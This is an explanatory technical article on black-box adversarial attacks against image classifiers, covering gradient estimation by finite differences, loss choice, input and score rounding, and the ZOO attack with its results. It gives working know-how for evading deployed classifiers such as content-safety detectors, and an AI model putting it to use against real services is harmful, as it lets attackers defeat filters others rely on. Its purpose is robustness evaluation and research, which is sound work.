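# Black-box adversarial attacks by gradient estimation: finite differences, natural evolution strategies and the Bandits attack

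## What the attacker can see and what counts as success

In a black-box adversarial attack, someone who can use a machine-learning model but cannot see inside it tries to make it produce a wrong output by altering its input. Image classifiers are the most studied targets. Many of these attacks use gradient estimation, in which the attacker submits slightly different versions of an image and uses the changes in the model's output scores to estimate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

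Later attacks followed the approach of three from 2017 and 2018. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time and measures the effect. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses natural evolution strategies (NES), changing every pixel at once in random directions. The Bandits attack, from *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), also uses what the attacker can guess about the gradient in advance.

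### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a vector of numbers, and returns a class from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every pixel value to between 0 and 1, and most of the work on these attacks does the same. Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels with three values per pixel, so its input has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries.

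From these the network computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the largest value. It is doubtful whether these numbers should be called probabilities, and some services return confidence figures that do not add to 1, so "score" is the safer word for any continuous number that a model returns for a class.

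A loss condenses the scores into a single number. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $p_y$ is the probability the network gives it. The loss is about 0.4 when $p_y = 0.67$ and 2.3 when $p_y = 0.1$. Engineers train a network by changing its weights to lower this loss, whereas the attacker changes only the image, to raise it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. An attacker who has the network can compute all 268,203 entries exactly in one backward pass, but a black-box attacker has to estimate them.

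### What counts as success

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies making such inputs against a deployed model under "evasion attacks". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the altered image $x'$ to any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns $x'$ to a class the attacker chose beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as $C(x') \neq y$ and $C(x') = y^*$, where $C$ gives the predicted label, $y$ is the true label and $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen class.

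Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target class. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three choices of target: a class drawn at random, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. A targeted success rate means little unless it is reported with the choice of target. In the NES paper, Ilyas and colleagues drew the target class at random for each image.

A classifier with 80% accuracy mislabels a fifth of its images, and Carlini and Wagner observe that an attack free to choose the easiest wrong class doesn't need to change those images. The evaluations that Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed in *SoK* therefore start with images that the classifier labels correctly, and count an attack as successful if the classifier's new label differs from the true one.

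"Slightly" needs a number. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. Two measures of its size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An attack must keep the chosen measure at or below a limit $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, but not the number of values that change. The NES paper used $\epsilon = 0.05$, which is 12.75, or about 13 grey levels, on an 8-bit image with values from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all 268,203 values by that much.

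The $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ilyas and colleagues call 4.0 a typical limit in the Bandits paper. An attacker could reach it by switching 16 colour values from 0 to 1, or by moving every value in the image by slightly less than 0.008, about two grey levels. The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows quite different images. A perturbation that changes every value by the full $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 26, well above 4.0.

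Interpreting an $\epsilon$ also requires knowing the pixel scale. The best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which the paper equated with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that bit is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they use the common ones largely because earlier work did. Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph. The limits are conventions that make tests comparable, and an image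 within them may still look odd.

### Climbing the loss inside the limit

With a loss and a limit in hand, an untargeted attack becomes an optimisation problem: find the $x'$ that makes $L(x', y)$ as large as possible while $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes many small steps, and after each one it returns the image to the allowed set if the step has left it. With $g$ for the gradient at the current image, $\eta$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the return to the allowed set, the update is

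$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) \quad \text{under } \ell_\infty$$

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta\, g / \|g\|_2\big) \quad \text{under } \ell_2$$

The method's name includes "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with $y^*$ and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for the desired class.

The two updates differ because the two limits constrain the step differently. A small step $v$ changes the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i v_i$, and the attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible. The $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so every value should move by the full $\eta$, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This update uses only the signs of the gradient entries. The $\ell_2$ limit applies to the length of the whole step, so moving one value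 further leaves less room to move the others. The sum is then largest when each value moves in proportion to its gradient entry, so the best step is the gradient scaled to length $\eta$.

For an image with two pixel values and a loss gradient of (4, −3), the $\ell_\infty$ step is $(\eta, -\eta)$, which raises the loss by about $7\eta$. The $\ell_2$ step is $(0.8\eta, -0.6\eta)$, which raises it by about $5\eta$. If the gradient were (4, −0.01), the $\ell_\infty$ step would be the same, but the $\ell_2$ step would barely change the second value.

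This arithmetic also suggests why invisible changes can flip a label. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, a sign perturbation of size $\epsilon$ shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The largest change to any pixel stays at $\epsilon$ however big the image is, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues think they are close enough to linear for the argument to apply.

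To return to the allowed set under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Under $\ell_2$, the attacker shrinks the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. The values must also stay between 0 and 1 to form a valid image. With the NES paper's step size of 0.01 and limit of 0.05, a pixel value reaches that limit after five steps in the same direction.

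A single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) make the case for taking many steps in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of five example images from two small-image datasets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points inside the limit. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated higher peaks might exist. This is encouraging for the black-box attacker, who can put a usable gradient estimate straight into a procedure that already works.

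### What a query returns

An attacker with white-box access has the network itself and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and receive outputs, and each input together with its output is one query. "Black-box" covers both query access and a weaker case, in which the attacker cannot query the target at all and has to prepare the image on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope the image also fools the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls the case without direct access "no-box".

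Which attacks are possible depends on how much of the model's output the attacker can see. The most open services return a score for every class. The attacker can then compute the loss at any image they submit and estimate its slope from the values at two neighbouring images, a method called finite differences. Services with few classes tend to return every score. The NES paper gives the example of Clarifai's detector of unsafe images, which in 2018 returned the probability that an image was unsafe. Because there were only two classes, this probability determined both scores.

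Services with thousands of classes more often show only the scores of the highest-ranked few, which is called top-k access. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned a list whose length varied from image to image, with confidence scores that did not add up to 1. In a targeted attack, the desired class is usually missing from the list at first, so the attacker has no score to increase. The NES paper solved this by starting from an image of the desired class and gradually changing it towards the original image. Suya and colleagues counted 164 black-box attacks published up to 2023 and found only one designed for top-k scores, although they regard top-k access as the most likely form of access to a deployed classifier.

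Some services return only labels. Google Photos attached tags to a user's pictures without scores, and a face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match". With such services, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the output unless it moves the image across the boundary between two classes. Attacks exist for this setting, but the attacker has to find the boundary before learning anything from it.

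An attacker who can't see the full scores can need many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the same Inception v3 network at all three levels of access. Compared with full scores, the median number of queries was about four times as high when only the top class and its score were visible, and more than 200 times as high when only the top label was. The label-only figure is based on 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the other two, and label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that they still take thousands, while the strongest attacks that use scores can succeed with dozens.

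### The query budget

A test must therefore set the largest number of queries the attacker may send, as well as the goal and the limit $\epsilon$. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the task as starting from a correctly classified image and finding, within $n$ queries, an image inside the perturbation limit whose margin is negative. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack fails if the attacker uses all $n$ queries without finding such an image. Among attacks that succeed equally often, the one that uses fewer queries is better.

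The query budget depends partly on money. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least \$2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about \$2,400, and one with 10,000 about \$18. Rate limits and slow responses also limit the number of queries, and an attacker may not want to draw attention by sending thousands of near-identical images. In contrast, Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs encrypted on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody counts the queries.

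Published budgets vary just as widely. The Bandits paper stopped every attack at 10,000 queries, while the NES paper allowed up to a million when the attacker could see full scores. The budget also limits the number of steps an attack can take. At 100 queries per gradient estimate, 10,000 queries allow 100 PGD steps. Using more queries per estimate gives better directions but leaves fewer steps.

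### Who runs such a test

Model owners and researchers run these attacks to measure how well a classifier resists an attacker who sees only its outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use the same interface as ordinary customers, and it reserves white-box tests for measuring the worst case. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box attacks prepared on other models. Reporting only the black-box figure would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

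Query attacks can also serve as a check on white-box ones. Some defences spoil the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so a white-box attack fails even though the network is still vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) discusses this problem under the name gradient masking. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, described gradient-based attacks as fast but brittle, and attacks that use only scores or labels as fairly reliable but slow. If an attacker with only scores does better than one with full access to the network, the most likely explanation is that the gradients are misleading. A successful attack proves a weakness, but if both attackers fail, their attacks may just have been too weak, as Carlini and Wagner point out.

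Researchers disagree about how much credit a defence deserves for making attacks take more time or queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that robustness has not increased if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. It also says that any serious evaluation should assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries. This seems right for claims about the network itself. The owner of a paid service has a narrower concern, which is whether an outsider with a realistic budget will succeed. For that owner, a tenfold rise in the number of queries has some value, at least until someone finds an attack that needs fewer.

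## Measuring how the loss changes in one direction

A gradient estimate starts with a simple measurement: the attacker moves the image a short way in some direction and sees how much the loss changes. A direction $v$ is a vector with one entry per pixel value, giving how far that value moves relative to the others. The rate at which the loss rises along $v$ is the directional derivative, which equals the inner product of the gradient and the direction:

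$$D_v L(x) = \langle \nabla_x L(x), v \rangle = \sum_i g_i v_i$$

For the earlier two-pixel gradient (4, −3), the directional derivative along (1, 0), which changes only the first value, is 4. Along (0.6, 0.8) it is 0, even though the gradient is far from zero. A single measurement captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen direction.

A black-box attacker approximates this derivative with a finite difference. Optimisation researchers call methods that need only function values "zeroth-order". *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) still describes most black-box attacks as zeroth-order.

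### Forward and central differences

For a smooth loss and a small step $h$, a Taylor expansion gives the loss at the shifted image:

$$L(x + hv) = L(x) + h\,D_v L + \frac{h^2}{2} D_v^2 L + \frac{h^3}{6} D_v^3 L + \dots$$

Here $D_v^2 L$ and $D_v^3 L$ are the second and third derivatives along $v$. Subtracting $L(x)$ and dividing by $h$ gives the forward difference:

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x)}{h} = D_v L + \frac{h}{2} D_v^2 L + \dots$$

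Its error is of order $h$, so a step ten times smaller makes the error about ten times smaller. The central difference uses one image on each side of $x$:

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} = D_v L + \frac{h^2}{6} D_v^3 L + \dots$$

The second-derivative term is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The remaining error is of order $h^2$, so a step ten times smaller makes it about a hundred times smaller.

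The central difference takes two queries per direction, so measuring $k$ directions takes $2k$ queries. The forward difference takes one query per direction plus one at $x$, which is reused for every direction measured from that image, so the total is $k + 1$. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 pixel values, and measuring each one separately would take 536,406 queries with central differences or 268,204 with forward differences.

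*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses central differences. With one extra query at $x$, it also estimates the second derivative as $(L(x+hv) - 2L(x) + L(x-hv))/h^2$. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which was designed to save queries, uses forward differences. Forward differences cover nearly twice as many directions with the same number of queries. Central differences allow a larger step, which matters when the service rounds its inputs or outputs.

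### Which loss to measure

The attacker also has to decide which number to compute from the scores. The obvious candidate in a targeted attack is the probability $p_t$ of the desired class. Differentiating the softmax with respect to that class's own logit shows the problem with it:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial z_t} = p_t(1 - p_t) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial z_t} = 1 - p_t$$

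In the hardest example that Chen and colleagues report, Inception v3 classified a photograph as a bagel with 97.0% confidence and gave the target class, "grand piano", a probability of 0.0006%. The derivative of the piano probability with respect to the piano logit is then about 0.000006, while the derivative of its logarithm is almost exactly 1. A change to the image that raised the logit by 0.1 would raise the probability by only about 0.0000006, but its logarithm by 0.1.

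Taking the logarithm of $p_t$ doesn't change the direction of the gradient. The gradient of $p_t$ is $p_t$ times the gradient of $\log p_t$, so an attack that uses only the signs of the entries takes the same step with either, provided the scores are precise enough. In the pseudocode of the NES paper by Ilyas and colleagues, the attack measures differences in the raw probability and then takes the sign of the gradient estimate.

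The logarithm matters more when the loss has several parts. ZOO minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a weighted classification loss, and a signal of a few millionths would be negligible beside the first term. A loss that compares two classes has a similar problem. In the bagel example, the difference between the two probabilities is about 2,500 times as sensitive to the bagel logit as to the piano logit, so following its gradient would mostly lower the bagel score and barely raise the piano score. Chen and colleagues found the logarithm essential because one class so often dominates the output. Tu and colleagues allow any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, but also use the logarithm in their experiments.

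The logarithm works poorly when the true class's probability, $p_y$, is close to 1. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy tries to lower $\log p_y$, whose derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $1 - p_y$. This derivative is 0.03 at 97% confidence and 0.000001 at 99.9999%. At even higher confidence, 32-bit arithmetic may round $p_y$ to exactly 1, and the measured loss then stops changing.

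A margin loss, which compares the logarithms of two classes, avoids both problems. ZOO's targeted version is

$$f(x, t) = \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} \log p_i - \log p_t,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

and its untargeted version is

$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log p_y - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The attacker tries to lower the loss in both kinds of attack. The targeted loss measures how far the log-probability of the desired class is below that of the most probable other class. For the bagel it starts at $\log 0.97 - \log 0.000006$, or about 12. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far above the other classes the attacker wants the desired class to be. Chen and colleagues use $\kappa = 0$ by default, so the loss stops falling once the desired class is as probable as the most probable other class.

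Carlini and Wagner had used the same kind of loss on logits, which a black-box attacker can't see. But the softmax divides every class by the same sum, so that sum cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = z_i - z_j$$

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this identity to run Carlini and Wagner's attack with only the model's output probabilities. Until the attack's loss reaches its floor, its derivative is 1 with respect to one of the two logits it compares and −1 with respect to the other, even when one class has nearly all the probability.

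White-box evidence also favors the margin. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that attacks based on cross-entropy can't push a logit beyond a certain limit, while attacks based on a logit loss can. That limit matters to an attacker who wants a very confident wrong answer, but probably much less to one who stops at the first wrong label.

Computing the margin requires the score of a second class. The identity also assumes that the scores come from a softmax, and Ilyas and colleagues judged that Google Cloud Vision's scores were neither probabilities nor logits. The logarithms of such scores may still be useful, but their difference is no longer a difference between logits. The highest-scoring other class may also change between the two queries, in which case the finite difference mixes the slopes of two classes.

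### Choosing the step

In practice the attacker never has the exact loss. If each loss value may be wrong by up to $\rho$, the resulting error can reach $\rho/h$ in the central difference and $2\rho/h$ in the forward difference. Making $h$ smaller increases this rounding error but reduces truncation error, the error from the Taylor expansion.

For example, the cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier is $\log(1 + e^t)$ when the wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's by $t$. Its derivative at $t = 1$ is 0.7311. The table gives the finite differences at that point, first with exact loss values and then with the loss rounded to four decimals.

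| Step $h$ | Forward, exact loss | Central, exact loss | Forward, rounded loss | Central, rounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8137 | 0.7169 | 0.8136 | 0.7169 |
| 0.1 | 0.7407 | 0.7309 | 0.7400 | 0.7305 |
| 0.01 | 0.7320 | 0.7311 | 0.7300 | 0.7300 |
| 0.001 | 0.7312 | 0.7311 | 0.7000 | 0.7500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7311 | 0.7311 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.7311 | 0.7311 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller steps are always at least as good when the values are exact, but with rounded values, the best forward difference in the table comes from a step of 0.01 and the best central difference from a step of 0.1. With smaller steps than these, the estimates get worse, and eventually both queries return the same number.

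The step that minimises the sum of the two errors is about $2\sqrt{\rho / M_2}$ for a forward difference and $(3\rho / M_3)^{1/3}$ for a central one, where $M_2$ and $M_3$ are the sizes of the second and third derivatives along $v$. In the example, these steps are about 0.03 and 0.12. An attacker doesn't know $M_2$ or $M_3$, so they have to find a workable step by trial and error.

Published attacks use quite different step sizes. Chen and colleagues set $h = 0.0001$ in all their experiments. They accept that numerical accuracy is a concern, but note that an attack can succeed with only the signs of the gradient. In 32-bit arithmetic, a loss near 12 may be off by about 0.0000005, which at this step size can cause an error of up to 0.005 in the central difference. That error is harmless if the derivative is 1, but it can hide a derivative of 0.001 or reverse its sign. The second-derivative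 estimate divides by $h^2$, so the same rounding could cause an error of as much as 190.

They ran into this kind of problem on MNIST. Their attack at first changed a variable $w$ and computed the pixel value as $(1 + \tanh w)/2$, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The curve is almost flat near those two ends. For a pixel at 0.999, a step of 0.0001 in $w$ moves the pixel by about 0.0000002. The estimated gradients vanished, so for MNIST they changed the pixels directly and clipped them to the valid range. They kept $w$ for CIFAR-10, where most pixels are not close to either end.

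Tu and colleagues set the step to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Their bound on the estimation error contains a term that grows with the square of the step, which favors a small step. But the bound assumes exact loss values, so it includes no penalty for a step that is too small. *You Only Query Once* (2021), which allows only two queries per image, notes that a large step biases the estimate and a small one makes it unstable.

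In the Bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues tuned the step by grid search and chose 0.1 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 0.01 for $\ell_2$ attacks. These values aren't directly comparable with ZOO's 0.0001, because ZOO applies its step to one pixel value, while the Bandits attack divides its step among all of them.

### When the image has only 256 levels

These steps all assume that the classifier receives pixel values as real numbers. A tester with a local copy of the network can supply them in that form. Someone who uploads an ordinary image file to a service can usually set each value only to a whole grey level, with levels about 0.0039 apart. The figures that follow are calculated, not measured.

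The NES paper perturbs each pixel value with random noise of standard deviation 0.001, which is 0.255 grey levels. If the image starts at whole grey levels and is rounded back to them after the noise is added, a value changes only when its noise exceeds half a level, or 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction. Rounding therefore leaves about 95% of the values unchanged and moves nearly all of the rest by one full level.

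Rounding the image changes the direction of the perturbation, so the classifier receives a different direction from the one the attacker sampled. The cosine similarity between the two is about 0.52. If the attacker ignores this and attributes the change in loss to the original noise, the estimate becomes noisier. The attacker can avoid this without extra queries by rounding the image first and then using the rounded perturbation as the direction in the calculation.

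ZOO's step of 0.0001 is 0.0255 grey levels, so if a pixel starts at a whole level, rounding removes the step. The two queries then contain the same image, and a deterministic classifier returns the same scores for both, so the difference is zero.

After a few attack steps, the pixel values in the attacker's stored image are no longer whole grey levels. Most pixels will still give a difference of zero, but about one in twenty will be so close to a rounding threshold that the two queries fall on opposite sides of it. Such a pixel changes by a full grey level, but the formula divides by a step of only $2h = 0.0002$, so the estimate for that pixel is nearly 20 times too large.

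The Bandits attack is vulnerable to the same problem. If its step of 0.1 is the total length of a move that changes all 268,203 values equally, each value changes by about 0.05 grey levels.

Steps large enough to survive rounding increase the truncation error. The smallest possible change to a pixel value is one grey level, which is 39 times ZOO's step. A step that large would multiply the central difference's truncation error by about 1,500, although the error may have been tiny to begin with. Raising the NES noise to a standard deviation of one grey level would leave only 38% of the values unchanged after rounding, but it would also give each random perturbation an $\ell_2$ length of about 2, half the typical limit of 4.0 for a whole attack. At that distance, the slope between two queries may differ noticeably from the slope at the current image.

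Most published evidence on rounding concerns the finished adversarial image, not the queries used to find it. Bu, Duan and colleagues (*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, 2019) tested 20 attack tools and found that 14 succeeded less often when their images were converted to whole grey levels. The success rate fell by more than 50 percentage points for eight tools, and from 100% to about 10% in the worst cases. Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to reduce quality only slightly, but warned that it matters when the changes to the image are very small. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the classifier. Anyone testing a service that accepts ordinary image files should do the same and also round every query before sending it.

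### When the scores have only two decimals

Rounding the outputs causes a different failure. In 2018, the demonstration page for Google Cloud Vision displayed scores as whole percentages. If a service similarly rounds probabilities to two decimals, a central difference with the NES paper's step of 0.001 divides the change in score by 0.002, so the estimated slope must be a multiple of 5. A true slope much smaller than 5 in magnitude is estimated as 0, 5 or −5.

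The rounding hides larger changes in the logits when the prediction is more confident. In a two-class classifier at exactly 50%, changing the difference between the logits by 0.02 is enough to change the displayed figure. At 97%, the difference has to fall by about 0.16 before the display changes to 96%. An attack that starts from a confident prediction therefore gets its poorest feedback at the start.

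A target class with a probability of 0.0006% would appear as 0.00. Its probability would have to grow more than 800-fold before the display showed 0.01, and no small step will do that. Taking the logarithm afterwards can't restore the missing digits, and $\log 0$ is minus infinity, so the difference between two such values is undefined. Replacing zeros with a small positive number avoids the undefined difference but adds no information. Just above zero, the logarithm exaggerates the rounding. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the log probability by 0.69, while a change from 0.96 to 0.97 raises it by 0.01.

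Averaging over many directions helps only if some of the queries cross a rounding threshold. If the true score is 0.002 away from the nearest threshold and each perturbation shifts it by 0.0001, every query returns the same number, and more queries with the same step size add no information. The attacker needs larger steps, or a starting image whose scores change more when it is perturbed.

A few queries at the start of a test can usually identify the fault. Sending the same image twice shows whether the service is deterministic, which matters because some defences deliberately add noise to the scores. The tester can then try several step sizes $h$ in one direction and look for a range where the estimate stays roughly constant. If the estimate is exactly zero for small steps, then jumps, then shrinks as $h$ grows, the likely cause is rounding, either of the image or of the scores. Changing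 pixels by whole grey levels helps distinguish the two, since such changes survive the rounding of the image. If the scores still don't change, the output is probably too coarse or the loss is saturated. With ZOO's hinge loss, a zero difference can also mean that the attack has already succeeded. A tester who skips these checks may record a classifier as robust when the attack never measured a slope.

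## Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to measure each entry separately, with one central difference per pixel value. On Inception v3, a single PGD step then takes 536,406 queries, which would have cost about \$1,280 at Clarifai's 2018 price. Even a 64 by 64 colour image takes 24,576 queries per gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

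In the Bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues credit ZOO, by Chen and colleagues, as the first black-box attack to use finite differences in this basic form. ZOO is now mostly of historical interest because later attacks need far fewer queries. But Chen and colleagues already knew that estimating full gradients on large images would take too many queries, and most of their method consists of ways to avoid doing so.

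### The objective

ZOO takes its objective from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. Instead of fixing a limit $\epsilon$ in advance, it looks for the valid image $x$ that minimises

$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x, t)$$

where $x_0$ is the original image and $f$ is the hinge loss on log probabilities described earlier. The first term costs no queries, since the attacker has both images. The constant $c$ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a lower loss. If $c$ is too small, the minimum may be an almost unchanged image that fools nobody. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger perturbation than it needed.

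On small images, Chen and colleagues searched for a good $c$ by running the attack up to nine times per image, starting from $c = 0.01$. This was impractical on ImageNet, so they set $c = 10$ for every image.

Because ZOO sets no limit $\epsilon$ on the perturbation, its success rate means little without the average distortion. The attack also keeps running after it finds its first adversarial image to shrink the perturbation, so its query count depends heavily on whether the tester stops counting at the first success or at the end.

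### Updating 128 values at a time

Coordinate descent changes one or a few variables at a time and keeps the rest fixed. In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 pixel values at random, measures the slope at each with two queries (256 in total), and changes all 128 together. The algorithm would work with one value at a time, but a GPU handles batches more efficiently. With the queries needed for one full Inception v3 gradient, ZOO can update the image about 2,095 times, each time using slopes measured at the current image.

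Chen and colleagues tried two rules for turning a slope $g_i$ into a change. The first is Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. For each pixel value it keeps a running average of the slopes and another of their squares:

$$M_i \leftarrow 0.9\,M_i + 0.1\,g_i \qquad\qquad v_i \leftarrow 0.999\,v_i + 0.001\,g_i^2$$

Adam scales up both averages to correct for their starting at zero, giving $\hat M_i$ and $\hat v_i$, and changes the pixel value by $-\eta\,\hat M_i / \sqrt{\hat v_i + 10^{-8}}$. On the first visit to a pixel value, $\hat M_i = g_i$ and $\hat v_i = g_i^2$, so the value moves by almost exactly $\eta$ whether the slope is 5 or 0.005. On later visits it moves by a similar amount if the slopes keep the same sign, and by much less if they alternate. An error in the size of a slope therefore has little effect, but an error in its sign moves the pixel value in the wrong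 direction.

The second rule is Newton's method, which also uses the second derivative $s_i$. If the loss as a function of one pixel were a parabola with current slope 4 and second derivative 8, it would be lowest at a pixel value $4/8 = 0.5$ below the current one. ZOO changes the pixel by $-\eta\,g_i/s_i$, a fraction of that distance. When $s_i$ is zero or negative, the formula no longer leads to a minimum, so ZOO uses $-\eta\,g_i$ instead.

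Estimating the second derivative adds only one query per iteration, for a total of 257 instead of 256, because the same query at $x$ is used for the whole batch.

Even so, Adam usually ran faster than Newton's method and left smaller perturbations. This is probably because many image classifiers are piecewise linear, so the difference between two logits has no curvature except where the pieces meet. The estimated second derivative is then mostly the known curvature of the distance term plus the rounding error described earlier.

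### Searching a smaller noise image

Updating in batches doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. In 1,500 iterations, ZOO measures 192,000 slopes. If it sampled uniformly at random from 268,203 pixel values, it would miss nearly half of them.

On ImageNet, ZOO therefore optimises a small noise image, for example 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, then enlarges it to 299 by 299 by bilinear interpolation and adds it to the photograph. The classifier still receives a full-size picture, but the attacker has only 3,072 values to optimise. In 1,500 iterations, ZOO updates each value about 62 times on average. Each measurement now makes a smooth change across a patch of the photograph instead of changing a single pixel value.

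The restriction can also rule out every solution, because a perturbation made of smooth patches may not fool the classifier on a difficult image. Chen and colleagues address this with a hierarchical attack, which starts with a 32 by 32 noise image, enlarges it to 64 by 64 when the loss has almost stopped falling, and later to 128 by 128. Each stage starts from the noise found in the previous one, so the finer search begins with the broad pattern in place. The number of unknowns rises from 3,072 to 12,288 to 49,152, still less than a fifth of the full input. Later attacks replaced plain enlargement with compact spaces learned from data.

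With tens of thousands of unknowns, choosing among them uniformly at random uses many queries on background. ZOO's importance sampling instead favours the areas where the noise has already changed most. It divides the image into 8×8 regions and bases the sampling probabilities on the largest change in each. In the attack on the bagel photograph, the red values had changed more than the green and blue ones, so they received more of the later queries. However, a region that has changed little so far is rarely sampled, even if changing it would help the attack. Chen and colleagues don't use importance sampling at the 32×32 stage, so that the attack first searches the whole space.

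### Results on small images

Chen and colleagues attacked the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as Carlini and Wagner, and did not shrink the search space. They drew 200 images from each dataset for untargeted attacks and 100 for targeted attacks, aiming each of the 100 at all nine wrong classes.

The ZOO paper compares its attack with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and with a substitute-model attack, which crafts adversarial images on a substitute trained on the target's outputs. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which probably improved that attack's results. The table gives success rates and average $\ell_2$ distortions, with the last column showing Carlini and Wagner's attack run on the substitute.

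| Test | White-box | ZOO, Adam | ZOO, Newton | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 1.50 | 100%, 1.52 | 33.3%, 3.61 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 98.9%, 2.06 | 26.7%, 5.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.20 | 100%, 0.24 | 25.3%, 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40 | 97.0%, 0.54 | 5.3%, 5.74 |

The fast gradient sign method did better on the CIFAR-10 substitute, with 76.1% untargeted success, but it used an $\epsilon$ of 0.4. ZOO came close to the white-box attack on both success and distortion, so replacing exact slopes with finite differences weakened the attack very little here.

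Chen and colleagues reported ZOO's running time in minutes and its iterations, but not its queries. One MNIST run of 3,000 iterations takes 768,000 queries, and the search for $c$ allows up to nine runs. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues report that ZOO uses about 1.5 million queries per MNIST image and 510,000 per CIFAR-10 image, or about two full-length runs in each case.

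Tu and colleagues report much lower query counts for ZOO, 13,000 to 36,000 on MNIST and 10,000 to 26,000 on CIFAR-10, depending on the initial weight of the loss. They counted queries only up to the first success and used a reduced noise image. Published query counts for ZOO on MNIST can therefore differ by a factor of 100 between two papers, and comparing a newer attack with only the larger count makes the newer attack look better.

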